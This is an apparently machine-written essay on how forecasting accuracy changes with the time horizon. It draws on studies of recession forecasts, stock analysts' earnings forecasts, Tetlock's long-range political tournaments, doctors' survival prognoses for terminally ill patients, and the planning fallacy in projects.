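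Economists rarely forecast a recession in advance. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers average growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 and counts any year in which output fell as a recession. There were 153 such years, about 12% of the total. In April of the year before, the Consensus forecast was for falling output in only 5 of them. The number rose to 14 by that October, 84 by April of the recession year and 118 by October of the recession year. Forecasters had missed the other 35 recessions with less than three months of the year left. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were about as poor.

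False alarms were less common. In April of the year before, forecasters predicted a recession for only 8 of the 1,153 years that did not have one.

These counts make forecasters look worse than they are, because the forecasters gave a single growth figure rather than a probability. If there is a 30% chance that output will shrink by 3% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is growth of 1.2%. If the recession happens, an economist who saw the danger will appear to have missed it. Picking out recession years afterwards also guarantees that forecasts for those years look too optimistic on average. For the same reason, forecasts for boom years look too pessimistic, as An and colleagues found.

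Forecasters' revisions are better evidence that they made poor use of what they knew. In recession years, they lowered their growth forecasts in small steps, so one cut tended to follow another. Someone who noticed this pattern could have made a larger cut sooner. The revisions may look gradual partly because they are averaged across forecasters who receive the same news at different times.

Career incentives could also make forecasters cautious, since a false alarm may hurt a forecaster's reputation more than a correct warning helps it. An and colleagues think a lack of information is somewhat more likely to explain the failures, partly because forecasters also missed booms. But incentives could explain the missed booms too, because an economist who fears standing out will avoid extreme forecasts in both directions.

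### How analysts' errors grow

It's difficult to say how much of the error in GDP forecasts was avoidable, because other methods often can't improve on the Consensus average. For company profits there is a better method to compare with, at least beyond the first year.

De Silva and Thesmar (2021), in *Noise in Expectations*, studied stock analysts' forecasts of earnings per share for US companies over the following three financial years. The companies' results came from 1990 to 2020. De Silva and Thesmar took the median of the forecasts that analysts issued within 45 days of a company's latest annual results. They compared it with statistical models that learned from the previous five years of accounting and share-price data. They then divided the difference in squared error into three parts:

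analysts' error − model's error = bias + noise − information advantage

Suppose a model based on public data predicts earnings of $2.00 a share, but analysts typically forecast $2.40 for companies with such data. The extra 40 cents is bias. If they forecast $2.70 for one company, the other 30 cents may be noise or may reflect information missing from the model, such as what they learned from talking to the managers. De Silva and Thesmar separated noise from such information by checking, across thousands of companies, how closely these unexplained differences matched unexpectedly high or low earnings.

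| Years ahead | Analysts' error | Best model's error | "No change" error | Information advantage | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 15.6 | 20.1 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 36.7 | 26.2 | 34.9 | 4.6 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 42.4 | 25.1 | 35.1 | 5.6 | 12.6 | 8.7 |

All figures are percentages of average squared earnings. The last three columns are averages over seven models and use earnings divided by the share price, so they don't exactly add up to the difference between the first two.

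One year ahead, the analysts beat the best model because their extra information outweighed their bias and noise. Two years ahead, they did worse than a forecast that repeated the latest earnings. Three years ahead, their squared error was about 70% larger than the best model's. At long horizons, economists forecasting GDP or inflation tend to be about as accurate as a simple benchmark, but the analysts were much less accurate than theirs.

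Three-year forecasts exist mainly for larger, older and more profitable companies, but this difference doesn't explain why bias and noise rise with the horizon. When de Silva and Thesmar kept only cases with forecasts at all three horizons, both still rose roughly in a straight line.

If analysts know how earnings behave, noise in their forecasts should shrink as the horizon lengthens, because they should rely more on the long-run average and react less to each piece of news. De Silva and Thesmar suggest that when a good forecast is hard to make, analysts fall back on a rough guess that stays close to current earnings and varies randomly from case to case. Their model reproduces the growth of both bias and noise with the horizon, but they assume that people rely more on the guess when forecasting is harder, without explaining why.

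Weaker incentives could also contribute, because an analyst may take less care over a forecast that nobody will check for three years. Some of the bias may be deliberate, if analysts gain from something other than accuracy. The error figures don't show whether analysts believed their own forecasts.

Using more analysts reduces noise but doesn't eliminate it. For forecasts three years ahead, de Silva and Thesmar estimate that noise would fall from 6.5 with one analyst to 3.2 with an unlimited number, so about half of the noise is shared among analysts.

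The study's 2021 working paper found that the analysts' information advantage stayed roughly constant over the three years. In the published article, de Silva and Thesmar (2024) report that it decays rapidly, though they still find that bias and noise increase strongly.

An assumption in the working paper may account for part of the change. De Silva and Thesmar assumed that analysts give their private information the right weight. If analysts instead add 60 cents to a forecast because of news that is worth 30, the method overestimates their information by a factor of two. When they relaxed this assumption in an appendix, they found such overreaction at long horizons but not at short ones, and the information advantage then declined slightly. This doesn't fully explain the published result, which was a rapid decline. The appendix also relied on the questionable assumption that the number of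 analysts following a company is unrelated to their private information.

The analysts' forecasts add less to a good statistical model as the horizon lengthens. In the 2021 figures, adding them to the best model reduced its error by 36% at one year, 8% at two years and 3% at three. This could be because the forecasts lose information rapidly, or because they contain the same amount of information but growing noise makes it harder to extract.

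## Tournaments and long-range political forecasts

Economists forecast growth and inflation every quarter, but a particular war or election happens at most once, so researchers usually score political forecasts by running a tournament. The organisers write questions, each with a deadline and a rule for settling the answer. Entrants give probabilities, which the organisers score after the deadline. All entrants face the same questions, so a hard set doesn't favour anyone.

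### What Expert Political Judgment found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* presented the results of what *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes as the first large-scale geopolitical forecasting exercise. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 forecasts. A typical question offered three answers, and the experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* gives the example of whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

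Tetlock and colleagues reject the claim that the book shows experts predict no better than a chimp throwing darts, though Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) notes that people often cite it that way. They say that experts struggled to beat educated people from other fields, and had trouble beating base rates when forecasting economic indicators and changes of leader or policy. Educated people and base rates are both harder to beat than random guessing. Kokotajlo (2019) goes further than the chimp claim in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, writing that many of the experts did worse than chance.

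An expert can know more than a chimp and still get a worse score. Suppose a question has three possible answers, each of which comes true equally often, and the score is the sum of the squared errors for all three, so lower is better. The chimp gives each answer a probability of one third and scores 0.67. An expert who puts 80% on her favourite and 10% on each of the others scores 0.83 if her favourite comes true 45% of the time. She picks the right answer more often than chance, but her overconfidence outweighs that advantage. If she gave her favourite 45% and the others 27.5% each, she would score 0.65 and narrowly beat the chimp.

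Tetlock's experts had a bias of this correctable kind. According to the investing site CXO Advisory's summary of his book, they overestimated the probability of change from the status quo, and specialists did this more than non-specialists. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, reports that simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past beat the experts, and that more sophisticated statistical models beat them by a wide margin.

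Collins also cites Bryan Caplan's argument that Tetlock may have been harder on the experts than they deserved. The answer format gives this some support, because random guessing does well when someone else has already narrowed the possible futures to three. Random guessing could not produce a plausible list of successors to a president, for example.

Tetlock's book contains less evidence about long horizons than its reputation suggests. Tetlock told Muehlhauser that its "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years, because few of the ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005. Tetlock later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser found a smaller difference between short-term and long-term scores than he had assumed when he first heard this claim. The rate of decline varied with the region, the period and the kind of outcome.

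The tournament also provides little evidence about conditional forecasts. John Cochrane objected that some experts' comparative advantage is in understanding causes, which would help with such forecasts. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner accepted that the tournament had failed to capture this advantage. Experts may be better at conditional forecasts, but Cochrane's argument isn't evidence that they are.

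### Accuracy within a year

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran another tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, generally about events between a month and a year away. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. Each year the project named its most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and had them work in teams the following year. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, so luck can't explain most of their success.

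Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Muehlhauser reproduces a graph of accuracy at each horizon from one of the project's unpublished reports. The graph measures accuracy as the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happens than to one that doesn't, so 0.5 means no ability to tell them apart. About 375 days before a question closed, regular forecasters scored close to 0.5, while superforecasters scored well above it and did roughly as well as they did at 125 days.

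Because both groups answered questions from the same tournament, the comparison between them is good evidence that the skill horizon depends on the forecaster. It is weaker evidence about how fast foresight declines, because many questions were about whether something would happen by a given date. Such questions get easier as the date approaches, even if nobody gets better at predicting the event.

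Suppose a region has a 50% chance of a large earthquake within a year, and the risk is constant over time. A forecaster who knows only this can expect a Brier score of 0.25 at the start. Halfway through the year, her expected score is 0.15, because the earthquake may already have happened and, if it hasn't, there is less time left. With a month to go, it is 0.03. Her accuracy improves greatly, but she is no better at predicting an earthquake tomorrow than one in eleven months' time.

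Most of the project's forecasts had horizons of one to six months, so they also can't show how far beyond a year the superforecasters' advantage would extend.

### Forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked some experts for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years, the last of which came due in 2022. He and his colleagues scored two sets of these forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with at least one test explosion. In 1997, they also estimated the probability that borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

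To give forecasters a fair chance, Tetlock and colleagues chose topics where between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. They also left out countries that were obviously not going to change. It would be unreasonable to expect anyone to name the US president 25 years ahead, and too easy to predict that Iceland won't build a nuclear bomb.

The table gives the average Brier scores. The benchmark always predicts the share of cases that changed within the period. Skill is approximate because the published scores have only two decimals.

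| Topic | Years ahead | Share that changed | Benchmark's score | Non-experts' score | Experts' score | Non-experts' skill | Experts' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | below 0 | about 0 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
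| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Across all three horizons, experts on nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-experts. Both groups were well calibrated, and nearly all of the experts' advantage came from better resolution (0.046 versus 0.023). At 25 years, the experts had given an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, while the non-experts had given 52% and 13%.

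The experts didn't achieve this by predicting proliferation everywhere. When they gave proliferation a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

Expertise made no detectable difference on border questions, where experts averaged 0.097 and non-experts 0.092. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a nuclear bomb takes well-understood engineering steps, while the causes of secession and border wars are much less clear. In 1997, one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

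Experts on proliferation were also more consistent in adjusting for time. If a country has a constant 20% chance of getting a bomb in each five-year period, the chance is 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than this formula implies, and the proliferation experts came closest to it. A smaller increase isn't necessarily a mistake, because the risk may not be constant. Someone who expects a government to either build a bomb soon or abandon the attempt should raise her estimate less.

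### How much of the growing error comes from base rates

Tetlock and colleagues estimate that the Brier score rose by 0.005 a year for borders and 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons, or 2.5 times as fast for borders. Because they round both figures to three decimals, the unrounded ratio could be anywhere from just under two to nearly four. More importantly, both figures include the effect of rising base rates.

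For nuclear weapons, the benchmark's error was 0.08 higher for 25-year forecasts than for 5-year forecasts. The experts' error rose by only 0.03 and the non-experts' by 0.05, so rising base rates can account for the whole increase in both groups' errors. Relative to the benchmark, both groups were more skilful at 25 years than at 5.

For borders, the benchmark's error also rose by 0.08, while the forecasters' rose by 0.09, from 0.06 to 0.15. At five years, the forecasters' error was two thirds of the benchmark's. If that proportion had stayed the same, their error would have risen to only about 0.11. Rising base rates therefore explain roughly 60% of the increase in the forecasters' error, and a loss of skill explains the rest.

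The benchmark's error rose by the same amount for both topics, so base rates don't explain why forecasters' error grew faster for borders. Skill fell between 10 and 25 years for both topics, but for nuclear weapons this followed a large rise between 5 and 10 years. That rise may be weak evidence about foresight, because only one of the 42 five-year questions had a positive answer (Pakistan, asked about in 1997), which left skilled forecasters almost nothing to detect.

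### How much weight the 25-year study can bear

The study had only 13 forecasters in 1988, including four proliferation experts, and 34 in 1997, including eleven experts. The small number of events is an even bigger problem. All the skill at predicting new nuclear powers comes from forecasts about India, Pakistan and North Korea, and the last two count twice because both rounds asked about them. The statistical tests compare average scores for 126 combinations of country and period, but Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests settled several of these at once, so the statistical tests understate the uncertainty.

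The forecasters could only answer in steps of 10 percentage points. If they thought a probability was closer to zero than to 10%, they had to answer zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier score, but it hides whether the experts could tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk. The forecasters also spent only about an hour on all the nuclear questions, so experts with more time might have done better.

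The experts' advantage does not seem to come only from ruling out the easy countries. Tetlock and colleagues found that it remains among the three countries that did acquire nuclear weapons. That test is weak by itself, because anyone who predicts proliferation everywhere will do well on countries chosen for having proliferated. The experts also did better in a more convincing test, which added countries that caused serious concern but did not get the bomb, such as Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya.

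The scores also reflect only one of the ways history could have gone. In 1997, proliferation experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and non-experts put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. If one had happened, the non-experts would have scored better, with 0.73 against the experts' 0.85 (lower is better). Nobody knows whether the experts judged this risk correctly or were lucky.

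### Why distant questions can look easier

Tetlock and colleagues asked about the same countries at each horizon. On most forecasting websites, people choose which questions to answer, and they may avoid long-range questions that look hopeless.

Forecasts can seem to become more accurate with distance when the long-range questions are easier. Suppose a website has a hard question about an election next month and an easy one about whether a treaty will still be in force in two years. Forecasts of the election have an error of 0.20. Forecasts of the treaty have an error of 0.06 two years ahead and 0.02 a month ahead, so the error on that question is three times as large at the longer range. Yet the average error is 0.11 for the one-month forecasts and 0.06 for the two-year forecasts, which cover only the treaty.

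Something similar may be happening in the PredictionBook and Metaculus data that niplav analysed. On PredictionBook, questions with longer ranges had slightly better scores, with a correlation of −0.05 between range and error. On Metaculus, the correlation was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero. Only the comparison within individual questions, described earlier, showed that forecasts made further ahead were less accurate on both websites.

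We can't tell from these data where the skill horizon lies. niplav fitted two kinds of curve to the forecasts on each Metaculus question and extended them to the point where accuracy would match random guessing. One kind gave an average of 4.4 years and the other about 5 × 10²⁰ years. The 48,000 Metaculus data points are also less informative than the same number of forecasts from separate people would be, because they are successive values of each question's community median.

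*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) shows a similar pattern in 743 scored predictions by staff of the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, such as whether a grantee would hire certain staff or reach a milestone by a given date. About half of the predictions came true. The staff's Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%, which is a skill of 0.13. They were reasonably well calibrated, except when they were very confident, but their resolution was low. Prieto found no clear relationship between accuracy and horizon.

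He suggests that staff avoided distant questions that seemed too hard to predict, and that they may have picked well-defined processes for their longer forecasts, where the number and complexity of the steps matter more than the time they take. If a laboratory starts an experiment six months late, the result is no harder to predict, although the forecast's horizon is six months longer.

These predictions are closer to an overseer's task than most tournament questions are, because staff make them while deciding whether to recommend a grant. In both cases, nobody sees the outcomes of rejected options. Staff usually scored their own predictions, which may have made the results look better than they were.

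### What old forecasts can teach

Researchers can avoid waiting decades for results by scoring forecasts that people made long ago. Muehlhauser looked for such forecasts and concluded that we can learn little from them, partly because of vague wording and missing records. One forecast from 1964, for example, was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be.

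Even precise forecasts rarely came with probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Most of the older forecasting exercises lacked a benchmark, so a high success rate might just mean that the questions were easy. Few forecasters had much reason to be accurate, because nobody had a definite plan to check their answers. When one method outperformed another, the studies usually couldn't show why, because they weren't randomised experiments.

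Muehlhauser also questions how well the results would transfer to his own work in grantmaking. Tetlock chose his questions carefully and gave them precise answers, while grantmakers write theirs quickly and often lack a base rate. But some grants depend on stable long-run trends, which may be easier to predict than elections. An overseer judging an AI agent's actions would be similarly unsure whether a political forecaster's record applies to her.

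Some readers replied that asking whether long-range forecasting is feasible is too general, because anyone can predict that the Sun will exist in ten years but nobody can predict a coin toss tomorrow. They suggested measuring predictability separately for each kind of question, starting with the best forecasters and the easiest questions. One reader proposed giving people descriptions of historical situations they don't recognise and asking what happened next, which would produce long-range results immediately. It would be hard, however, to find cases that the forecasters don't already know.

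Tetlock and colleagues write that the 25-year study might not exist without Muehlhauser's prodding. It has precise questions, probabilities and benchmarks, which most older exercises lacked. To deal with the choice of questions, they propose that optimists and sceptics about long-range forecasting take turns writing questions that the other side should find difficult. Before seeing the results, each side would state how much a given result would change its mind. They also recommend testing forecasters on simulated battlefields or financial markets, where researchers can run the same situation many times and measure how likely each outcome was.

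## Doctors' predictions of how long patients will live

Doctors who care for dying patients make predictions as part of their ordinary work, whereas tournament organisers have to invent questions. A prognosis is one expert's judgement about one person, whom she has usually examined. Death is a definite outcome, public registers record its date, and the horizon can range from hours to years. Like the overseer of an AI agent, the doctor has to act on her prediction before anybody knows whether it is right.

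### Hospice patients in Chicago

For *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) telephoned doctors who had just referred a patient to one of five hospice programmes in Chicago and asked how long the patient would live. They analysed estimates from 343 doctors for 468 patients, most of whom had cancer. Half the patients died within 24 days.

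Christakis and Lamont divided each patient's actual survival by the predicted survival and called the prediction accurate if the ratio was between 0.67 and 1.33. A prediction of 30 days was accurate if the patient died between about day 20 and day 40. By this standard, 20% of predictions were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. The rule is strict for very short predictions, and a CancerNetwork commentary notes that a family may not care much about the difference between two days and four. But even when Christakis and Lamont accepted survival from half to twice the predicted time, only 34% of predictions were accurate.

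The ratio of predicted to actual survival averaged 5.3. A few very early deaths can raise this average a lot, because a patient expected to live 60 days who dies after two has a ratio of 30. The average also depends on how one groups the patients.

| Length of survival | Average ratio, grouped by actual survival | Average ratio, grouped by predicted survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 days | 8.0 | 1.9 |
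| 31–90 days | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 91–180 days | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| More than 180 days | 0.7 | 18.7 |

Doctors seem to do worst with the patients closest to death when patients are grouped by actual survival, but grouping them by predicted survival shows that doctors do worst when they predict the longest survival. Suppose a doctor gives two similar patients 60 days each, and one lives for 30 days and the other for 90. She is right on average, but grouping by actual survival makes her look too optimistic about the first and too pessimistic about the second. Judging economic forecasts by recession years alone has the same effect. Grouping by predicted survival is the fairer test of foresight, because nobody knows the actual survival when the prediction is made.

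Doctors who had known a patient for longer were more likely to be wrong. Christakis and Lamont suggest that a doctor with less invested in the outcome may judge better. If so, doctors' errors about patients they know well would resemble people's optimism about their own projects. In a commentary published with the study, Julia Smith agrees that doctors become attached to patients and hate to admit that death is near.

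There is only weak evidence that predictions become more optimistic with closeness to the patient. In Christakis and Lamont's study, each extra year of acquaintance raised the odds of an overly pessimistic prediction, compared with a correct one, by 12%. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) describes a later study in which the length of acquaintance made no difference, and nurses who had assessed the patient within the past day were more accurate than those who hadn't.

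### How much the studies vary

*A systematic review of physicians' survival predictions in terminally ill cancer patients* (Glare, Virik and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,563 predictions from eight studies, including those for the cancer patients from Chicago. The median prediction was 42 days and the median survival was 29. Doctors were right to within a week in 25% of cases and to within four weeks in 61%.

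Despite this optimism, doctors were fairly good at ranking patients by how long they would live. The rank correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.60, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The size of the bias varies greatly between studies. In the figures that White and colleagues collected, median predicted survival in the Chicago study was 77 days and median actual survival was 24, while in a study of 75 cancer patients the medians were 120 and 121. Shortening every prediction by about 30% would correct the bias if it were constant, but because it varies, this could make some groups' predictions worse.

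White and colleagues reviewed 42 studies with more than 12,000 predictions. When doctors or nurses chose from a list of time spans, they were right between 23% and 78% of the time. Studies with longer lists didn't always find lower accuracy. With two options, accuracy ranged from 32%, which is worse than tossing a coin, to 78%, and with seven it ranged from 34% to 73%. The patients, illnesses and settings differed so much that White and colleagues did not calculate an overall figure.

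### Is the middle range the hardest?

Orlovic, Droney and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life*, used a much larger sample, drawn from the routine records of 98,187 people in London with advanced illnesses. Clinicians had described each patient's prognosis as "days", "weeks", "months", "year" or "years". These terms had no set definitions, so Orlovic and colleagues chose the boundaries themselves and combined "year" and "years".

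| Time span | Share correct when clinicians predicted it | Share that clinicians predicted when it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Days (under 14 days) | 74% | 25% |
| Weeks (14–59 days) | 32% | 32% |
| Months (60–364 days) | 32% | 48% |
| A year or more | 83% | 79% |

The categories themselves produce much of the pattern in the middle column, where clinicians appear to predict well at very short and very long horizons and poorly in between. A prediction of "days" can be wrong only if the patient lives longer, and a prediction of "years" only if the patient dies sooner, but "weeks" and "months" can be wrong in either direction.

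The pattern disappears when the categories are turned into yes-or-no questions. By the published counts, clinicians were wrong about whether a patient would die within 14 days in 8% of cases, within 60 days in 16% and within a year in 22%. A benchmark forecast that everyone will survive is wrong in 10%, 22% and 41% of cases, so although the clinicians' error rises with the horizon, their skill relative to this benchmark also rises, from 0.16 to 0.31 to 0.46.

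The doctors' skill at 14 days is low because they rarely predicted "days". They did so for 3% of patients, but 10% died within 14 days. The one-year figure may be too high because Orlovic and colleagues appear to have counted everyone still alive when the study ended as surviving for a year. Almost half of the patients were still alive then, some of them only a few months after the prediction.

Dutch insurance records also show that doctors can correctly predict that a patient will die soon, but recognise it late. *Appropriate Timing of End-of-Life Care* covers patients who qualified for terminal care because a physician expected them to live less than 90 days. Of these patients, 87.6% died within that time, but half died within 15 days.

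The clearest evidence on horizons comes from *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022), which followed 1,833 people with advanced cancer in England and Wales. The same clinicians answered several kinds of question about the same patients. When a doctor and a nurse agreed on "days", "weeks" or "months or more", they were right 62% of the time. When doctors chose from ten narrower spans, most of them one or two weeks wide, they were right 32% of the time. Narrower categories can therefore halve the measured accuracy even if the doctors' foresight stays the same.

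Doctors also gave the probability that each patient would survive for 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 and 60 days. For each period, the benchmark in the table gives every patient the same probability, equal to the share of patients who survived that long.

| Days ahead | Doctors' Brier score | Benchmark's Brier score | Doctors' skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.070 | 0.118 | 0.41 |
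| 15 | 0.129 | 0.188 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.169 | 0.239 | 0.29 |
| 60 | 0.183 | 0.245 | 0.25 |

Doctors' skill was highest for predictions one week ahead and then fell slowly, with no dip at intermediate horizons. Differences in skill within the first week are uncertain because so few patients died on the first day. Stone and colleagues published much higher skill figures, falling from 0.98 at one day to 0.58 at 60 days. Their figures match those obtained by measuring skill against a forecast that every patient will die, which is an extremely poor benchmark for the next day.

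There is less evidence on predictions beyond a few months, and it is less consistent. Glare and colleagues found that predictions that a patient would live more than six months had no predictive value. In a study of 39 patients that White and colleagues describe, doctors' ability to tell who would survive scored 0.75 at three months and 0.57 at one year, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But three larger studies in the same review found scores between 0.74 and 0.78 at six months. *Decision tree model to predict one-year survival in ambulatory patients* (2026) notes that few studies have looked at predictions a year ahead.

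The accuracy of doctors' predictions depends on the patient's condition as well as the horizon. Glare and colleagues found that doctors' predictions explained 46% of the variation in survival (on a logarithmic scale) among the sickest patients and 24% among the fittest. Survival may be easier to predict for very sick patients because they show clear signs of decline, while a fitter patient's survival depends more on complications that haven't happened yet.

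### Asking for a date, a probability or a surprise

Doctors look less optimistic when they give probabilities. In the study by Stone and colleagues, doctors gave patients an average 58% chance of surviving 30 days, and 60% survived. For 60 days, both figures were 43%. But when doctors and nurses had to agree on a category of survival time, 27% of the patients died sooner than predicted and 11% lived longer.

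When a doctor has to choose one category of survival time, her answer can hide a risk she knows about. Suppose that 30% of patients with certain symptoms die within days, 45% live for weeks and 25% live for months. A doctor who knows this will be right most often if she predicts "weeks" for all of them. She will then miss every death within days, even though she knows the exact probabilities. A single-figure forecast of economic growth can hide the risk of a recession in the same way.

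White and colleagues describe one study of 127 patients in which probabilities of survival were more accurate than predicted dates of death at every horizon. The comparison favours probabilities, because it counted any answer of at least 70% as correct if the patient survived. A doctor who gives every patient a 90% chance of surviving until tomorrow will almost always be right by this rule, without knowing anything about the patients.

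Asking for a range can also give well-calibrated answers. Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, asked oncologists to estimate the survival times that 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would reach. Among 102 patients with a median survival of 12 months, about 10% died before the time that 90% were expected to reach, as accurate estimates would imply. Shiraishi, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Combined Use of Clinician Prediction of Survival and the Palliative Prognostic Index*, cite a pooled analysis that found a similar result for groups of patients but limited accuracy in single estimates for individual patients.

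The "surprise question" asks clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a certain time, usually a year. It is a quick way to find people who may need palliative care. *How accurate is the 'Surprise Question' at identifying patients* (White, Kupeli and colleagues, 2017) found 26 papers about it. Another review, cited in *Timely community palliative and end-of-life care*, estimated that 37% of the patients whose death would not have surprised the clinician died within the year.

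A doctor may be unsurprised by a death she considers only 20% likely. The answer "no" therefore doesn't correspond to any particular probability, and clinicians weren't necessarily wrong about the other 63%. The 37% is hard to judge without knowing what share of all the patients died within the year. The question also can't show which patients are at greatest risk, because the answer is only yes or no.

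### Doctors and prognostic scores

A prognostic score combines a patient's symptoms, and sometimes blood tests, according to a fixed formula. Doctors do better against these scores than two other groups of forecasters did against statistical methods. Simple statistical rules beat Tetlock's political experts, and models beat stock analysts at horizons of two and three years.

For 981 patients, Glare and colleagues could compare doctors' predictions with a model based on symptoms and other clinical facts. The predictions explained 51% of the variation in survival, and the model explained 35%. Together they explained only 54%, probably because the doctors had already taken most of the same facts into account.

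Stone and colleagues collected clinicians' predictions to test the PiPS models (named after the Prognosis in Palliative care Study), which predict whether a patient will live for "days", "weeks" or "months or more". Orlovic and colleagues cite the main results of that project, among others, and write that no score has consistently predicted survival better than clinicians.

Shiraishi and colleagues compared doctors' predictions with the Palliative Prognostic Index, a score based on physical functioning, eating, swelling, breathlessness and delirium. They studied 357 patients at a Japanese hospital who had stopped cancer treatment. Doctors and the score were almost equally good at telling who would die within three weeks (0.73 for doctors and 0.74 for the score, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing). Doctors predicted three weeks or less for only 37% of the patients who died in that time, compared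 with 59% for the score. But doctors also wrongly predicted it for fewer of the patients who lived longer, 11% compared with 28%.

A hospital could flag a patient if either the doctor or the score predicts death within three weeks. This would have flagged 72% of the patients who died within that time, but also 34% of those who lived longer. A quarter of the unflagged patients died within three weeks.

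More experienced doctors are not consistently better at predicting survival. The most experienced quarter of the doctors in the Chicago study were more accurate, but White and colleagues found mixed results across studies, and Shiraishi and colleagues found no significant difference between doctors with more and less than ten years of practice.

### What survival records leave open

An optimistic prognosis may reflect poor foresight or reluctance to give bad news. Christakis and Lamont reduced the effect of this reluctance by asking doctors for their best guess in private, and doctors refused for only 18 of 504 patients. The doctors' optimism is therefore hard to explain as kindness towards patients, though doctors may also avoid admitting the truth to themselves.

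Written prognoses can be ambiguous. Of the 620 patients Shiraishi and colleagues considered, 36 had no prognosis in their records and another 119 had one too vague to score, such as "short but uncertain". The doctors may have been unsure or may have preferred not to commit themselves. Excluding these patients could make doctors look more accurate than they are if the vague cases were the hardest to predict.

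A prognosis can also affect how long a patient lives by influencing treatment. If a doctor expects a patient to die within days and therefore stops giving antibiotics, the patient may die partly because of that decision, which makes the prognosis look more accurate than it was. If she expects the patient to live for months and orders another round of chemotherapy, the treatment may lengthen or shorten the patient's life. The problem is probably greatest in intensive care, where doctors often decide whether to continue life support. White and colleagues excluded intensive care patients from their review.

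These studies did not randomise treatment, so they can't show how much the prognosis affected survival. They also test only how well doctors predict survival, and a doctor who is good at this may still be poor at choosing between treatments.

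## Planned and actual costs and durations of projects

Projects tend to finish late and over budget, even though planners have advantages that should make their predictions more accurate. Unlike doctors, who predict what will happen to somebody else, planners usually predict how their own work will go, and they can influence the result by working longer hours, dropping features or spending more money.

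### The inside view and the outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished between two kinds of information. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as the plot and author of a new novel. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies other novels sold. They thought people rely too much on singular information and too little on distributional information.

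Kahneman and Tversky observed in a 1979 article that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take, even after missing many of their own schedules. They named this the planning fallacy. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) draws on their article to define it as the confident belief that one's own project will go as planned, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. The paper *Backward planning* distinguishes this from simply underestimating. Someone renovating a house for the first time may underestimate the work without committing the planning fallacy, because she has no past renovations to ignore.

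Kahneman and Tversky attributed the planning fallacy to planners' focus on the parts of the project, an "internal approach" now usually called the inside view. An engineer planning a database migration might allow one day for exporting the data, three for converting it and two for testing, six days in total. With the "external approach", or outside view, she would ask how long such migrations usually take. If her last eight took between 9 and 20 days, six days is a poor estimate, even if she can't say what will go wrong this time.

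The inside view leads to underestimates because a project has many parts, and each can go wrong. Suppose a project has 20 independent parts, each of which has an 80% chance of costing $10 million and a 20% chance of costing $20 million. A planner who adds up the most likely cost of each part gets a budget of $200 million. The expected cost is $240 million, and the chance of staying within the budget is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

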